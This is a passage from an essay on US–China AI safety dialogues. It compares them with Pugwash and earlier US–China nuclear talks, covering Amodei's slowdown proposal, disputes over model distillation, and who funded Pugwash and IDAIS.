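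On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to slow down. He warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom" and proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually cooperation with China. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for the second step so that competitors could discuss joint limits.

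Amodei also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on smuggling, and stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

From an American point of view, chip controls complement a slowdown. Earlier in the year, Amodei had estimated that Chinese companies might be six to twelve months behind Claude Mythos, according to Geopolitechs. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, the Americans would lose six months of their lead, which could be all of it. Chip controls would reduce that loss by slowing the Chinese companies too.

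Beijing had an equally clear reason to object, because Amodei's plan would slow both countries while keeping China behind, whereas the ABM Treaty allowed each country the same number of missile defense sites. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI, wins", did not want a slowdown either.

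### Influence and suspicion

AI companies have extraordinary access to political leaders, whereas Leo Szilard had to write to Khrushchev and hope for an answer. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a working lunch that G7 leaders held with technology executives in Évian, France, in June 2026. The companies invited included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By July, Altman had raised the need to slow development with White House officials.

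Company researchers have this access partly because governments need what they know, but their commercial interests make their advice suspect. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that regulation would protect Anthropic from new companies that could not afford to comply.

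Amodei may still be right about the danger. But the ozone scientists Peter Haas described were convincing partly because their conclusions hurt their employer, whereas a slowdown might help a company that is already ahead. The signatures from Meta may therefore be better evidence of sincere concern than Amodei's. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI dominant at the frontier, so a slowdown could leave Meta stuck behind them.

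Scholars at Fudan University pointed out that Anthropic released a report on AI leadership on 14 May 2026, during the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing. In it, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A company can sincerely want both safety talks with China and a lasting lead over it, but its researchers will find it harder to be seen as neutral scientists.

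### The dispute over copied models

American companies also accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation is standard practice when a company uses it on its own models, but American companies object when competitors violate their terms of service to use it on theirs.

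In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect copying of their models in China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The dispute grew after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came surprisingly close to the best American models. Tsinghua CISS notes that Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies used distillation.

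The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the charge is that Chinese companies broke the rules for using American models. At an unofficial meeting, a Moonshot researcher who described how the company trained its model could be supplying evidence for sanctions, and an Anthropic researcher who explained how the company detects copying could be teaching Moonshot how to evade it. Both companies' lawyers would probably advise them to avoid these subjects.

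### Chinese company researchers and Soviet academicians

Chinese company researchers are probably freer to speak on technical questions than Soviet physicists were. Soviet delegates often travelled with instructions and had to report on what they did. Chinese company researchers work for businesses that want foreign customers, and foreign scientists can check much of what they say about their open models without Beijing's permission.

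Company researchers may be less free to discuss policy. In a footnote to their brief for IAPS, an American think tank, Guest and Williams say they knew of fewer warnings about catastrophe from the heads of Chinese AI companies than from the heads of American ones, although some Chinese company figures had signed a statement at an IDAIS meeting. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that Chinese executives have also appeared alongside officials to promote Chinese AI to ministers from poorer countries. Rank also gave Soviet academicians some protection. Sakharov kept his membership of the Academy even in exile, whereas a company can dismiss an engineer.

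Private meetings may be more open. Samm Sacks also told KPBS that people could discuss sensitive issues more candidly in unofficial talks because they did not have to reach a public consensus. Nobody has published instructions to Chinese company researchers like those that Soviet delegates received before Lac Beauport. But the Soviet instructions became known only after historians went through the archives, so the lack of published Chinese instructions is only weak evidence that none exist.

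Researchers at state-backed laboratories may be the nearest Chinese equivalent to the Soviet academicians. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's, according to Singer. The lab's researchers know how to test models and have weaker commercial interests than company researchers.

### Safety practices without a treaty

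The best argument for including AI companies in the talks, whatever their motives, is that they can, without waiting for any government, change how they test models or how their employees report concerns. The Pugwash scientists had no comparable power, since none of them could stop his country's nuclear tests by changing how he worked.

By early 2025 more than 16 frontier AI companies, including China's Zhipu, had committed to following safety and security plans, according to Anthropic. In September 2024 the Chinese companies Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu announced joint work with Microsoft, Google and Meta on security standards for language models, as GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reported. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon promised to accept them too.

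Sheehan thinks domestic measures matter more for now than agreements between the two countries. In what he calls a "parallel" approach, each country adopts a practice because it finds it useful and tells the other what it has learned. Brookings suggests that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons worked this way, since neither leader's promise depended on the other's.

The approach works best for practices that place little burden on a company or protect it from its own mistakes. Hosting an on-site evaluator does not force a company to give up its lead, but working at half speed might. Amodei wrote that regulation would be the most effective way to slow development because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate.

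Evaluators that companies bring in voluntarily also have to convince outsiders that they are independent. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, according to The American Conservative. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust such an arrangement without seeing the findings, and would be unlikely to let foreign evaluators into Chinese companies. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint testing could be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. A Chinese company could still hire Chinese evaluators, and its researchers could learn from Americans at an unofficial meeting how much access those evaluators would need.

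## Who paid for the dialogues and who pays now

Many Americans in the 1950s doubted Pugwash because Cyrus Eaton, who paid for its first meetings, was friendly with Khrushchev and liked to publicize it. Outsiders have similar reason to doubt an evaluator whom Anthropic pays.

### Cyrus Eaton's offer

Eaton had made a fortune in steel, coal and railways. On 13 July 1955, four days after Bertrand Russell read out his manifesto, Eaton offered to pay for the conference it called for if the scientists held it at his lodge in Pugwash, in Nova Scotia, where he grew up. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) recounts that the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer for Monte Carlo. Russell's circle turned both men down because it did not want donors to set conditions.

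The scientists planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957 instead, but the Suez crisis made travel uncertain. They asked other wealthy people for money but received only refusals and small contributions. They went back to Eaton and accepted his condition, and in return insisted that he keep their conference separate from his other activities.

Eaton was very hard to replace. He paid the full cost of the first two conferences, and his assistant, Betty Royon, ran the office. At Lac Beauport she and a colleague processed nearly 1,000 pages, working at night so that participants could read each day's proceedings the next morning. Austrian public money made the third conference possible in 1958, but the Americans still had to raise their own travel costs. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. The organisers managed without him at Baden in July 1959, but returned to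 his lodge a month later. Joseph Rotblat later thought that poor organisation had made the Baden meeting less effective.

Eaton does not seem to have chosen what the scientists discussed, but he caused trouble by talking about it. In May 1958 Khrushchev answered a letter from him, and within days Eaton issued a public statement that discussed the Lac Beauport meeting, although the organisers had decided to publish nothing from it. He also held his own retreats at the lodge, which were also called Pugwash conferences, and few journalists distinguished the two series. American members repeatedly asked to drop the name "Pugwash", but their colleagues kept it.

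### The break of 1960

Khrushchev had good reason to cultivate Eaton because an American capitalist could help dispel the suspicion that Pugwash was a Communist front. He received Eaton in Moscow in September 1958. In May 1960 he walked out of a summit in Paris after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. He waited at the airport for Eaton and his wife to land, handed her a bouquet, and chatted with the couple for 20 minutes in front of the cameras before flying on to East Berlin.

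Eaton also won that year's Lenin Peace Prize, the Soviet counterpart to the Nobel Peace Prize. He accepted it in Pugwash in July before a crowd of about 5,000. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist on the scientists' own organising committee, came to give the speech. This was very bad publicity for Americans who wanted the conferences to look independent.

The organisers had discussed Eaton for much of a three-day meeting in June. They wanted to keep him quiet but feared making an enemy of him, since he had influence with newspapers and officials. Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet scientists, thought the Americans were worrying too much and reminded them that there would have been no meetings without Eaton. But the US presidential campaign was under way, and over the summer several Americans withdrew from the conference planned for Moscow. Jerome Wiesner explained to Topchiev in September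 that they were afraid of being attacked at home.

On 13 September a news agency reported that Eaton's "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet in Moscow because the State Department had refused to admit Chinese physicists. Three American organisers replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which one of them, Eugene Rabinowitch, edited. They acknowledged how much Eaton had paid but denied that he had started the conferences or had any say in their content. In future he could attend only as a guest, and they would not take his money. Royon lost her role as well.

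Sachse argues that Pugwash could become a channel to Washington only on the terms the Americans insisted on that year. The timing supports her, since Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to Moscow about two months after the break, and advisers such as Hans Bethe attended later conferences. But Kennedy won the election in between. His victory ended the campaign that had frightened people and soon put Wiesner and Rostow in the White House. Dropping Eaton also failed to protect Pugwash from Senator Dodd, who denounced it the following May.

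### Pugwash without a patron

The American group was short of money for the next few years. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, quotes figures on its finances from Paul Rubinson's study of the conferences. The group's leaders estimated in 1963 that they needed $50,000, but in most years they got by on about half that. In 1964 they took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. By October 1965 they had about $12,400 left and could count on another $5,000 from a small foundation, but they faced $26,450 in expenses, which left them about $9,000 short.

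The Ford Foundation rescued the Pugwash conferences in 1965 and 1966, at one point giving about $20,000 a year. By then the test ban was in force and Pugwash participants had advised a president. Eaton had paid earlier, when the British government still regarded the conferences as a Communist front. Big foundations have reputations to protect, so the first money for an unpopular dialogue may have to come from someone who does not mind criticism, and such people can be difficult to work with.

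Each national group paid for its own scientists to travel, and the central committee could help only a few of those who had no other funds, so scientists from remote countries often could not attend. The organisation also went for years without a central office because nobody knew whether it could pay for one.

Other Cold War dialogues found steadier donors. The Kettering Foundation of Ohio sponsored the Dartmouth conferences for decades, and private donors paid for the American side of the 1986 seismic project. Private money helped most clearly in the seismic project, because a group that depended on federal grants would have found it very difficult to challenge the Reagan administration's policy on nuclear testing.

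### Whether small sums still go far

Open Philanthropy paid for Rubinson's review, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was struck by how little Pugwash had cost. He estimated that $50,000 in 1963 was worth about $410,000 in 2019, which he rounded up to half a million. If the conferences helped bring about agreements between the superpowers, donors achieved a great deal with sums that the organisers could barely raise.

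A rough calculation supports him even if Pugwash's influence was slight. At $25,000 a year, the American group would have spent $250,000 in the ten years before the ABM Treaty. If that raised the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, donors were paying the equivalent of $25 million per treaty, at a time when the United States was spending billions on missile defence. The calculation excludes the London office, Soviet spending and the scientists' unpaid time, and it assumes that Pugwash had some effect, which nobody can prove.

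Karnofsky doubted that comparable meetings of leading scientists would now have trouble finding half a million dollars a year, because philanthropists give far more today than they did in the 1960s. If he is right, a donor who paid for such meetings would achieve little, since others would have funded them anyway.

Funding for AI safety has since grown greatly. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $400 million to the field in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. If a US–China dialogue on AI fails today, lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason. New donors may still be able to help, but more likely by funding meetings that the established foundations find too awkward to support.

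### Who pays for the AI dialogues

The funding of IDAIS is the easiest to trace, although most of the information comes from its donors. IDAIS's own website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists each meeting's hosts and partners but not its funders. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, and later became an independent charity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive sits on the forum's board.

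Three donors have published grants to the Safe AI Forum. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* describes two grants for work on AI policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* records a gift from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The Packard Foundation, a general-purpose Californian foundation, lists its support in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

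| Donor | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Not given | $1,167,513 | The Safe AI Forum's work on AI policy |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |

These grants total about $2.1 million, an average of roughly $530,000 a year over the four years from 2023 to 2026. That is close to what US Pugwash said it needed in 1963, after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is loose because US Pugwash was only one national group, and the Safe AI Forum also does research, advises other organisations and may have other donors.

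Nearly four-fifths of the money came from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, both major funders of work on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes Tallinn as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI.

Who pays on the Chinese side is much less clear. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners in the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai. The Berggruen Institute, a private American body, was the partner in Venice the year before, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). A partner might contribute money, rooms, staff or only its name, and IDAIS does not specify which. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing, so if it did contribute, some Chinese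 public money probably went into the meeting. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation whose founder signed the Shanghai statement, is a "social enterprise" according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025), which could mean that it is funded by fees, donations or both.

The Soviet Academy of Sciences hosted the Moscow conference in 1960, so there is a precedent for state money on one side and private money on the other. But the organisers could easily publish a list of who paid for what at each meeting. An American senator who wants to attack the dialogues will ask, and the answer would do less damage if it were already public than if he had to extract it.

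### When a donor leaves

A donor can also damage a field by losing interest in it. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the two largest private funders of nuclear security work, announced that it would withdraw after a final three-year programme worth $30 million. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that MacArthur had been giving about $15 million a year, out of $47 million from all private donors. Longview Philanthropy, a new funder, planned to give about $10 million a year, so the paper projected a gap of $5 million a year after 2023.

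Toma thought the gap would be harder to manage than it looks from the total. MacArthur had supported several organisations that had few other large donors, and its multi-year grants had few restrictions, which let the organisations hire good people and take risks. She expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She had spent more than 15 years in philanthropy, but this was a forecast, and she had reason to stress the danger because she was appealing for new donors. Her point about timing was hard to dispute, though. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine within a year of the announcement, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was due to expire in February 2026.

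The W. Alton Jones Foundation had dissolved and the Hewlett Foundation had ended its nuclear programme before MacArthur withdrew. Foundations change their priorities for respectable reasons, but these changes harm dialogues more than most projects because a dialogue can take years to produce results. Dartmouth proved useful to George Shultz in 1984, but a donor looking for results in 1982 could reasonably have concluded that it was a waste of money.

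IDAIS faces the same danger. Packard's two grants run for 12 months each, and the second is half the size of the first. If Open Philanthropy or Tallinn decided that other work on AI mattered more, the organisers would have to replace a large part of their known income. Government money would not necessarily be safer, since the official talks that began in Geneva in 2024 did not continue under the next president.

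### Whether donors' views keep people away

Eaton's case shows that a patron can make participants wary. American scientists pulled out of the Moscow conference partly because they feared for their reputations, and anti-Communists used his prize to attack the whole group. The Soviet government's open enthusiasm for Pugwash also worried the scientists.

With AI, a donor's opinions might matter as much as his friendships. A Chinese official, or an American who thinks talk of catastrophe is exaggerated, might expect a dialogue funded by people who fear catastrophe to reach conclusions its funders favor. The process behind Tallinn's gift could strengthen that expectation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund committee responsible for it does not take applications. It picks recipients to suit priorities that Tallinn helped write, and a few anonymous voters approve or reject each grant. This is a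 normal way for a wealthy donor to give, and it does not mean that Tallinn has any say over what IDAIS discusses.

The donors' views have not kept every important Chinese participant away. The head of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed the March 2024 Beijing statement. A co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and staff of a government research academy signed the 2025 Shanghai statement. But these signatories may not have known who was paying, and the lists of signatories don't show who turned down an invitation or why.

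The Chinese complaints documented earlier concern the US government and American AI companies. Beijing has already attacked Anthropic's plan for a slowdown, so anyone there who wanted to discredit the dialogues could easily point to Tallinn's early investment in the company.

Tallinn has been more discreet than Eaton, who insisted on giving one of the closing speeches at the Vienna conference. Tallinn signed none of the four statements that IDAIS issued between 2023 and 2025, though Max Tegmark, with whom he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, signed two.

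## US–China nuclear dialogues as a trial of the Soviet model

In May 1988, Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, went to Beijing to propose talks on nuclear arms control. He led a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that had spent much of the 1980s in private talks with Soviet scientists, and he wanted to start the same kind of talks with China. His Chinese audience first asked who paid for the committee. He said the money came from private foundations and from funds the committee had built up over the years.

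He succeeded, and other Americans later started more dialogues. These are the closest thing to a test of whether the Soviet method works with China, because they also concerned nuclear weapons and some of the same people ran them. Almost 40 years later, the United States and China still have no bilateral agreement limiting their nuclear weapons.

### From Pugwash to the National Academy

Zhou Peiyuan, the Chinese physicist at the first Pugwash conference, went to several more, including the one in Moscow in 1960. His government saw little value in arms control at the time. Wang recounts in *Controlled Exchanges* (2019) that in 1963 the premier, Zhou Enlai, asked Zhu Guangya, the technical head of China's bomb project, to assess the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Zhu called it "a big scam" because the Americans and Russians had already done most of the tests they needed and could do the rest underground,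 while China had not yet tested anything. He advised the government to learn to test underground as soon as possible.

American scientists began visiting China after President Nixon's trip in 1972. Their hosts wanted lectures on computers and particle physics, and some visitors used the invitations to raise arms control. By 1988 Panofsky was well known there as the official adviser on China's first large particle collider. About 30 people came to hear him speak, including the chief designer of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. His only American companion was a student who took notes. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist, then arranged a lunch between Panofsky and Zhu, who were both friends of his, and Zhu promised to do his best.

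Zhu needed permission from the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. Six Chinese specialists attended the first formal meeting that October. One of them, the weapons scientist Hu Side, later recalled that they reported to Zhu every night and that Zhu suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. The Chinese delegates were therefore under much the same supervision as Soviet delegates to Pugwash.

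They still made useful technical arguments. Hu, for example, explained why China saw little value in limiting underground tests to 10 kilotons. The difficult part of a hydrogen bomb is the primary, the smaller nuclear explosive that sets off the rest, and its yield is usually below 10 kilotons. He thought designers could run experiments even under a one-kiloton limit. Some of the Americans had designed nuclear weapons, so they could judge this argument for themselves, whatever Hu's instructions were.

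The talks lapsed after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. They resumed in California in 1991, the year Zhu became chairman of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control. All its members were government employees, and Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations. He also had arms control physics recognised as a branch of applied physics and began training students in it. The best-documented result of the dialogue is that China, whose bomb designers had known little about arms control, gained specialists who could negotiate.

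### China and the test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Richard Garwin, the longest-serving member of Panofsky's committee, counted the signature among the dialogue's important achievements. Li Bin, who once ran the arms control division of a Chinese weapons institute, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2011 that US–China nuclear exchanges had proved important during the treaty negotiations, though he was including official talks as well as unofficial ones.

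The Chinese weapons scientists expected the test ban before they met Panofsky. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping overruled the managers of the weapons programme and ended tests in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues concluded that foreign pressure could suddenly change Chinese policy, and that the United States would soon propose banning all tests because it had little left to learn from testing. They persuaded the government to speed up underground testing. When the Americans proposed a ban in 1992, the scientists secured a second accelerated series, partly to make warheads smaller. On 29 July 1996, hours after its last test, China announced that it would stop testing.

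China seems to have been preparing for a treaty it expected to have to sign. The dialogue may have made signing easier by providing Beijing with advisers who understood the treaty, but there is little evidence that China would otherwise have refused.

The dialogues more plausibly influenced one of the treaty's terms. China had long claimed a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, for purposes such as excavation. Panofsky argued against them, citing American and Soviet failures, and China had given up the claim by the time it signed. Panofsky believed the discussions had probably helped. The physicist He Zuoxiu, who had argued with him about the explosions, also changed his mind, but said it was because he had realised how much radioactive pollution they would cause. The Chinese archives that might show whether the discussions influenced China are mostly closed.

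### The weapons laboratories and the Cox Report

The National Academy's talks also led to the first meeting between experts from American and Chinese nuclear laboratories. From 1996 the laboratories worked together on practical problems, as the American and Soviet seismologists had. In their main project, the Americans supplied sensors, computers and software to show how China could guard and track its nuclear material.

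The exchanges ended when a House committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in later talks, dates the end to 1998. Wang dates it to 1999, when the committee's findings became public as the Cox Report. Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, edited a Stanford University study that challenged the report's evidence. May knew the subject well, but he had attended the October 1988 meeting and was defending contacts he had helped to start.

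Senator Dodd's attack on Pugwash in 1961 embarrassed the participants but did not stop the conferences, whereas the Cox Report helped to end a programme that would have made Chinese nuclear material harder to steal. The United States and China jointly removed enriched nuclear fuel from Ghana in 2017. Before agreeing to broader cooperation, however, China still wanted an American apology for the report and an acknowledgement that the earlier work had been legal, and Congress refused.

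### Fifteen years of semi-official talks

In 2004 the Pentagon began paying for a new US–China Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear strategy. By 2019 the two sides had met 22 times, half of them in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The meetings cost about $5 million in total, or roughly $230,000 each. The Americans wanted to learn how the Chinese thought about nuclear weapons and to prepare the way for official talks.

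Participants in the US–China nuclear dialogues spent the first four or five years mostly on vocabulary. In *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, Santoro and Gromoll (2020) explain that the Chinese associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they were alarmed to hear that the United States wanted to strengthen it. The National Academy's committee and its Chinese counterpart published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2008. China later led the five recognised nuclear powers in producing another.

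Some disagreements remained after both glossaries. Santoro (2022) notes that American experts usually take "strategic stability" to mean preventing nuclear crises and arms races, while Chinese experts apply it to foreign policy as a whole. This helps explain how Xi and Trump could apply the phrase to the whole US–China relationship in 2026 without promising anything about nuclear weapons.

Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part in the dialogue, admit that the Americans shared more information than they received. But most of what the Americans shared was already public, and they learned things from the Chinese that had not been published anywhere. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation sometimes disagreed with each other in front of the Americans. Officers from China's missile force at first stayed away, then sat silently against the back wall, and later joined the table and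 presented papers. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, remembers Hu Side's briefing on the modernisation of the Chinese arsenal as comprehensive.

The dialogues were not always a good guide to China's future forces. Chinese participants said that Beijing would not seek as many weapons as the United States and that American fears of a "sprint" to parity were unfounded. They also warned that China might build a larger and more varied force if it had to. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach 2026) reports that China now has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030. That would still be far fewer than the United States has, so the reassurance may still hold, but an American who had listened only to it would have been badly prepared for the expansion.

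The unofficial dialogue failed in its other purpose, which was to lead to sustained official talks. Presidents Bush and Hu Jintao agreed in 2006 to hold official nuclear talks, but their defence ministries met only once, at the Pentagon in April 2008. China postponed the next session because of an American arms sale to Taiwan. The Americans kept asking for official talks, and the Chinese eventually replied that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well.

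By the mid-2010s, several Chinese participants themselves wanted official talks. One of them told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". In *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, Wheeler (2014) had already advised Americans not to expect too much from the dialogues, though he thought they were worth continuing.

The Pentagon lost patience after the Chinese did not hold the Beijing sessions due in 2018 and 2019 and sent more junior people to Hawaii. According to Yao, China had postponed the 2018 session because of American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department. She adds that Chinese participants were finding it harder to get visas, and that some had been harassed at American airports. The Americans formally ended the dialogue in March 2020. The National Academy's talks, which did not depend on Pentagon money, were still going later that year.

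### Why China would not accept limits

China objected to joining arms control talks mainly because its arsenal was much smaller than those of the superpowers. Its official position in 1988 was that the superpowers should first stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and make deep cuts. Equal limits would have required enormous American reductions or allowed an enormous Chinese build-up, while unequal limits would have made China's inferiority permanent.

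A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy. If an attacker can destroy nine-tenths of the missiles it can find, a country that reveals the positions of 1,000 missiles still has 100 to retaliate with, while one that reveals the positions of 50 has only five, which a modest missile defence might stop. The Chinese participants expected American officials to press them for such details. They also feared that official talks would put nuclear weapons at the centre of the relationship and make it adversarial, as they believed had happened between Washington and Moscow.

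The missile force was also cautious. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of Li Bin's views, its officers lacked confidence because they had little scientific expertise and almost no experience of discussing nuclear policy.

A country with a weaker nuclear arsenal can still accept some agreements. The Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States when it signed the 1963 test ban, and China was in an even weaker position when it signed the 1996 test ban. Both treaties restricted testing but did not limit how many weapons a country could build. China was also willing to discuss nuclear terrorism and the security of nuclear materials, where its weaker arsenal was not a disadvantage.

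The Americans also refused an important request. In almost every session, the Chinese asked the United States to accept that it would always be vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. Senior Americans conceded that this was already an "objective fact", but said that no president could admit it to Congress or to allies such as Japan. For Beijing, limiting Chinese missiles but not American interceptors would have been a poor bargain. In 1988 Panofsky had told his hosts that the ABM Treaty especially benefited China because it kept a small deterrent effective, but the United States left the treaty in 2002.

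Chinese experts now make the case against missile defence to Americans, just as Americans once did to Soviet scientists. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences helped organise unofficial talks in China in July 2025. Peach reports that many Chinese participants objected to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned defence against all missile attacks. The Americans agreed that it might be destabilising, but said it would be expensive and was unlikely to work before Trump left office. The Chinese participants said that people in China now considered the country's existing arsenal too small even for minimum deterrence.

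Nobody expected an arms control treaty soon. The participants suggested advance notice of missile launches and talks on managing incidents at sea and in space. Afterwards the Americans briefed two State Department offices on these ideas. In October Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume.

Another unofficial dialogue, held in 2024 and 2025, covered how to prevent accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes an idea in which either Americans or Chinese would take the lead in raising the subject with each of the other nuclear-armed states, depending on who had the better relationship with it.

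### Who deserves credit for the Lima statement

The biggest success that participants in recent talks have claimed is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. By then, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been meeting for five years. Colin Kahl, the head of the American team, said the talks had revealed agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, according to Brookings' transcript of a discussion among participants, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). He was proud that the two presidents had then endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, went further, crediting the progress to the glossary of AI terms that the two teams published in August 2024, three months before the presidents met in Lima.

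By the standard applied to the ABM Treaty, the dialogue deserves credit if it gave the leaders an idea they would not otherwise have acted on. But the idea was already American policy. In its 2022 nuclear review, published when Kahl was its head of policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same, so China did not need an unofficial meeting to learn what the United States wanted.

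The dialogue may still have changed some Chinese minds. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games for the dialogue in which an AI system caused an accident and nobody could tell which country owned the system. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, recalled that almost everyone stressed the need to keep humans in control, but they may already have held this view when they arrived. None of the speakers described a Chinese colleague who had changed his mind, whereas two Americans watched the head of the Soviet delegation change his during 1964.

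Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, gave a more persuasive example of its influence. Early on, each team wrote memos about how military AI could fail. Meserole thought that people who believed their rival did not understand the dangers would be tempted to cut corners on safety to keep up, and that the memos weakened the case for doing so. If he is right, the talks improved each team's beliefs about the other, but he did not say whether any generals read the memos.

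The statement also required little of either government. Neither had announced a plan to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and the statement does not stop either from using AI to detect an attack or advise a president. Peach points out that the agreement is not binding. Xi may have accepted it because Biden's officials asked him to and he had no reason to refuse.

The talks probably made the wording familiar and gave Chinese officials experts to consult. But they are less likely to have been decisive than the US–Soviet talks were for the ABM Treaty, where the chance was at most about half. Xiao Qian, who had been in the dialogue from the start, said it had achieved its original aims of communication and mutual understanding, but that tension between the governments had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited".

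### Restoring the military talks

Sarah Beran's account of how unofficial meetings helped restore the military talks in 2023 is better evidence because she used them for that purpose as an official. She can say which ideas her side tried out there before raising them in formal negotiations. Nobody has described a similar sequence for the Lima statement.

But her account comes from only one side, and she now has a reason to speak well of such meetings. KPBS notes that she is about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several of them. The achievement was also fairly modest, since it restored contacts that both militaries had used until the year before. Biden and Xi could probably have done this without unofficial help, but testing the ideas in private first let each government avoid making a public offer that the other might reject.

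## AI safety dialogues modelled on Pugwash since 2023

Beran's colleagues could try out ideas in unofficial meetings because the conversations stayed private. The scientists who attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) also talk in private, but at the end they publish a joint statement under their own names. They have met five times since October 2023.

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize.

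### The five statements

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, contains the group's statement, which 19 people signed. The signatories thought AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They asked governments to register the most capable models, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Any system that crossed a "red line" would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, but the group did not say where the lines should be. It also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

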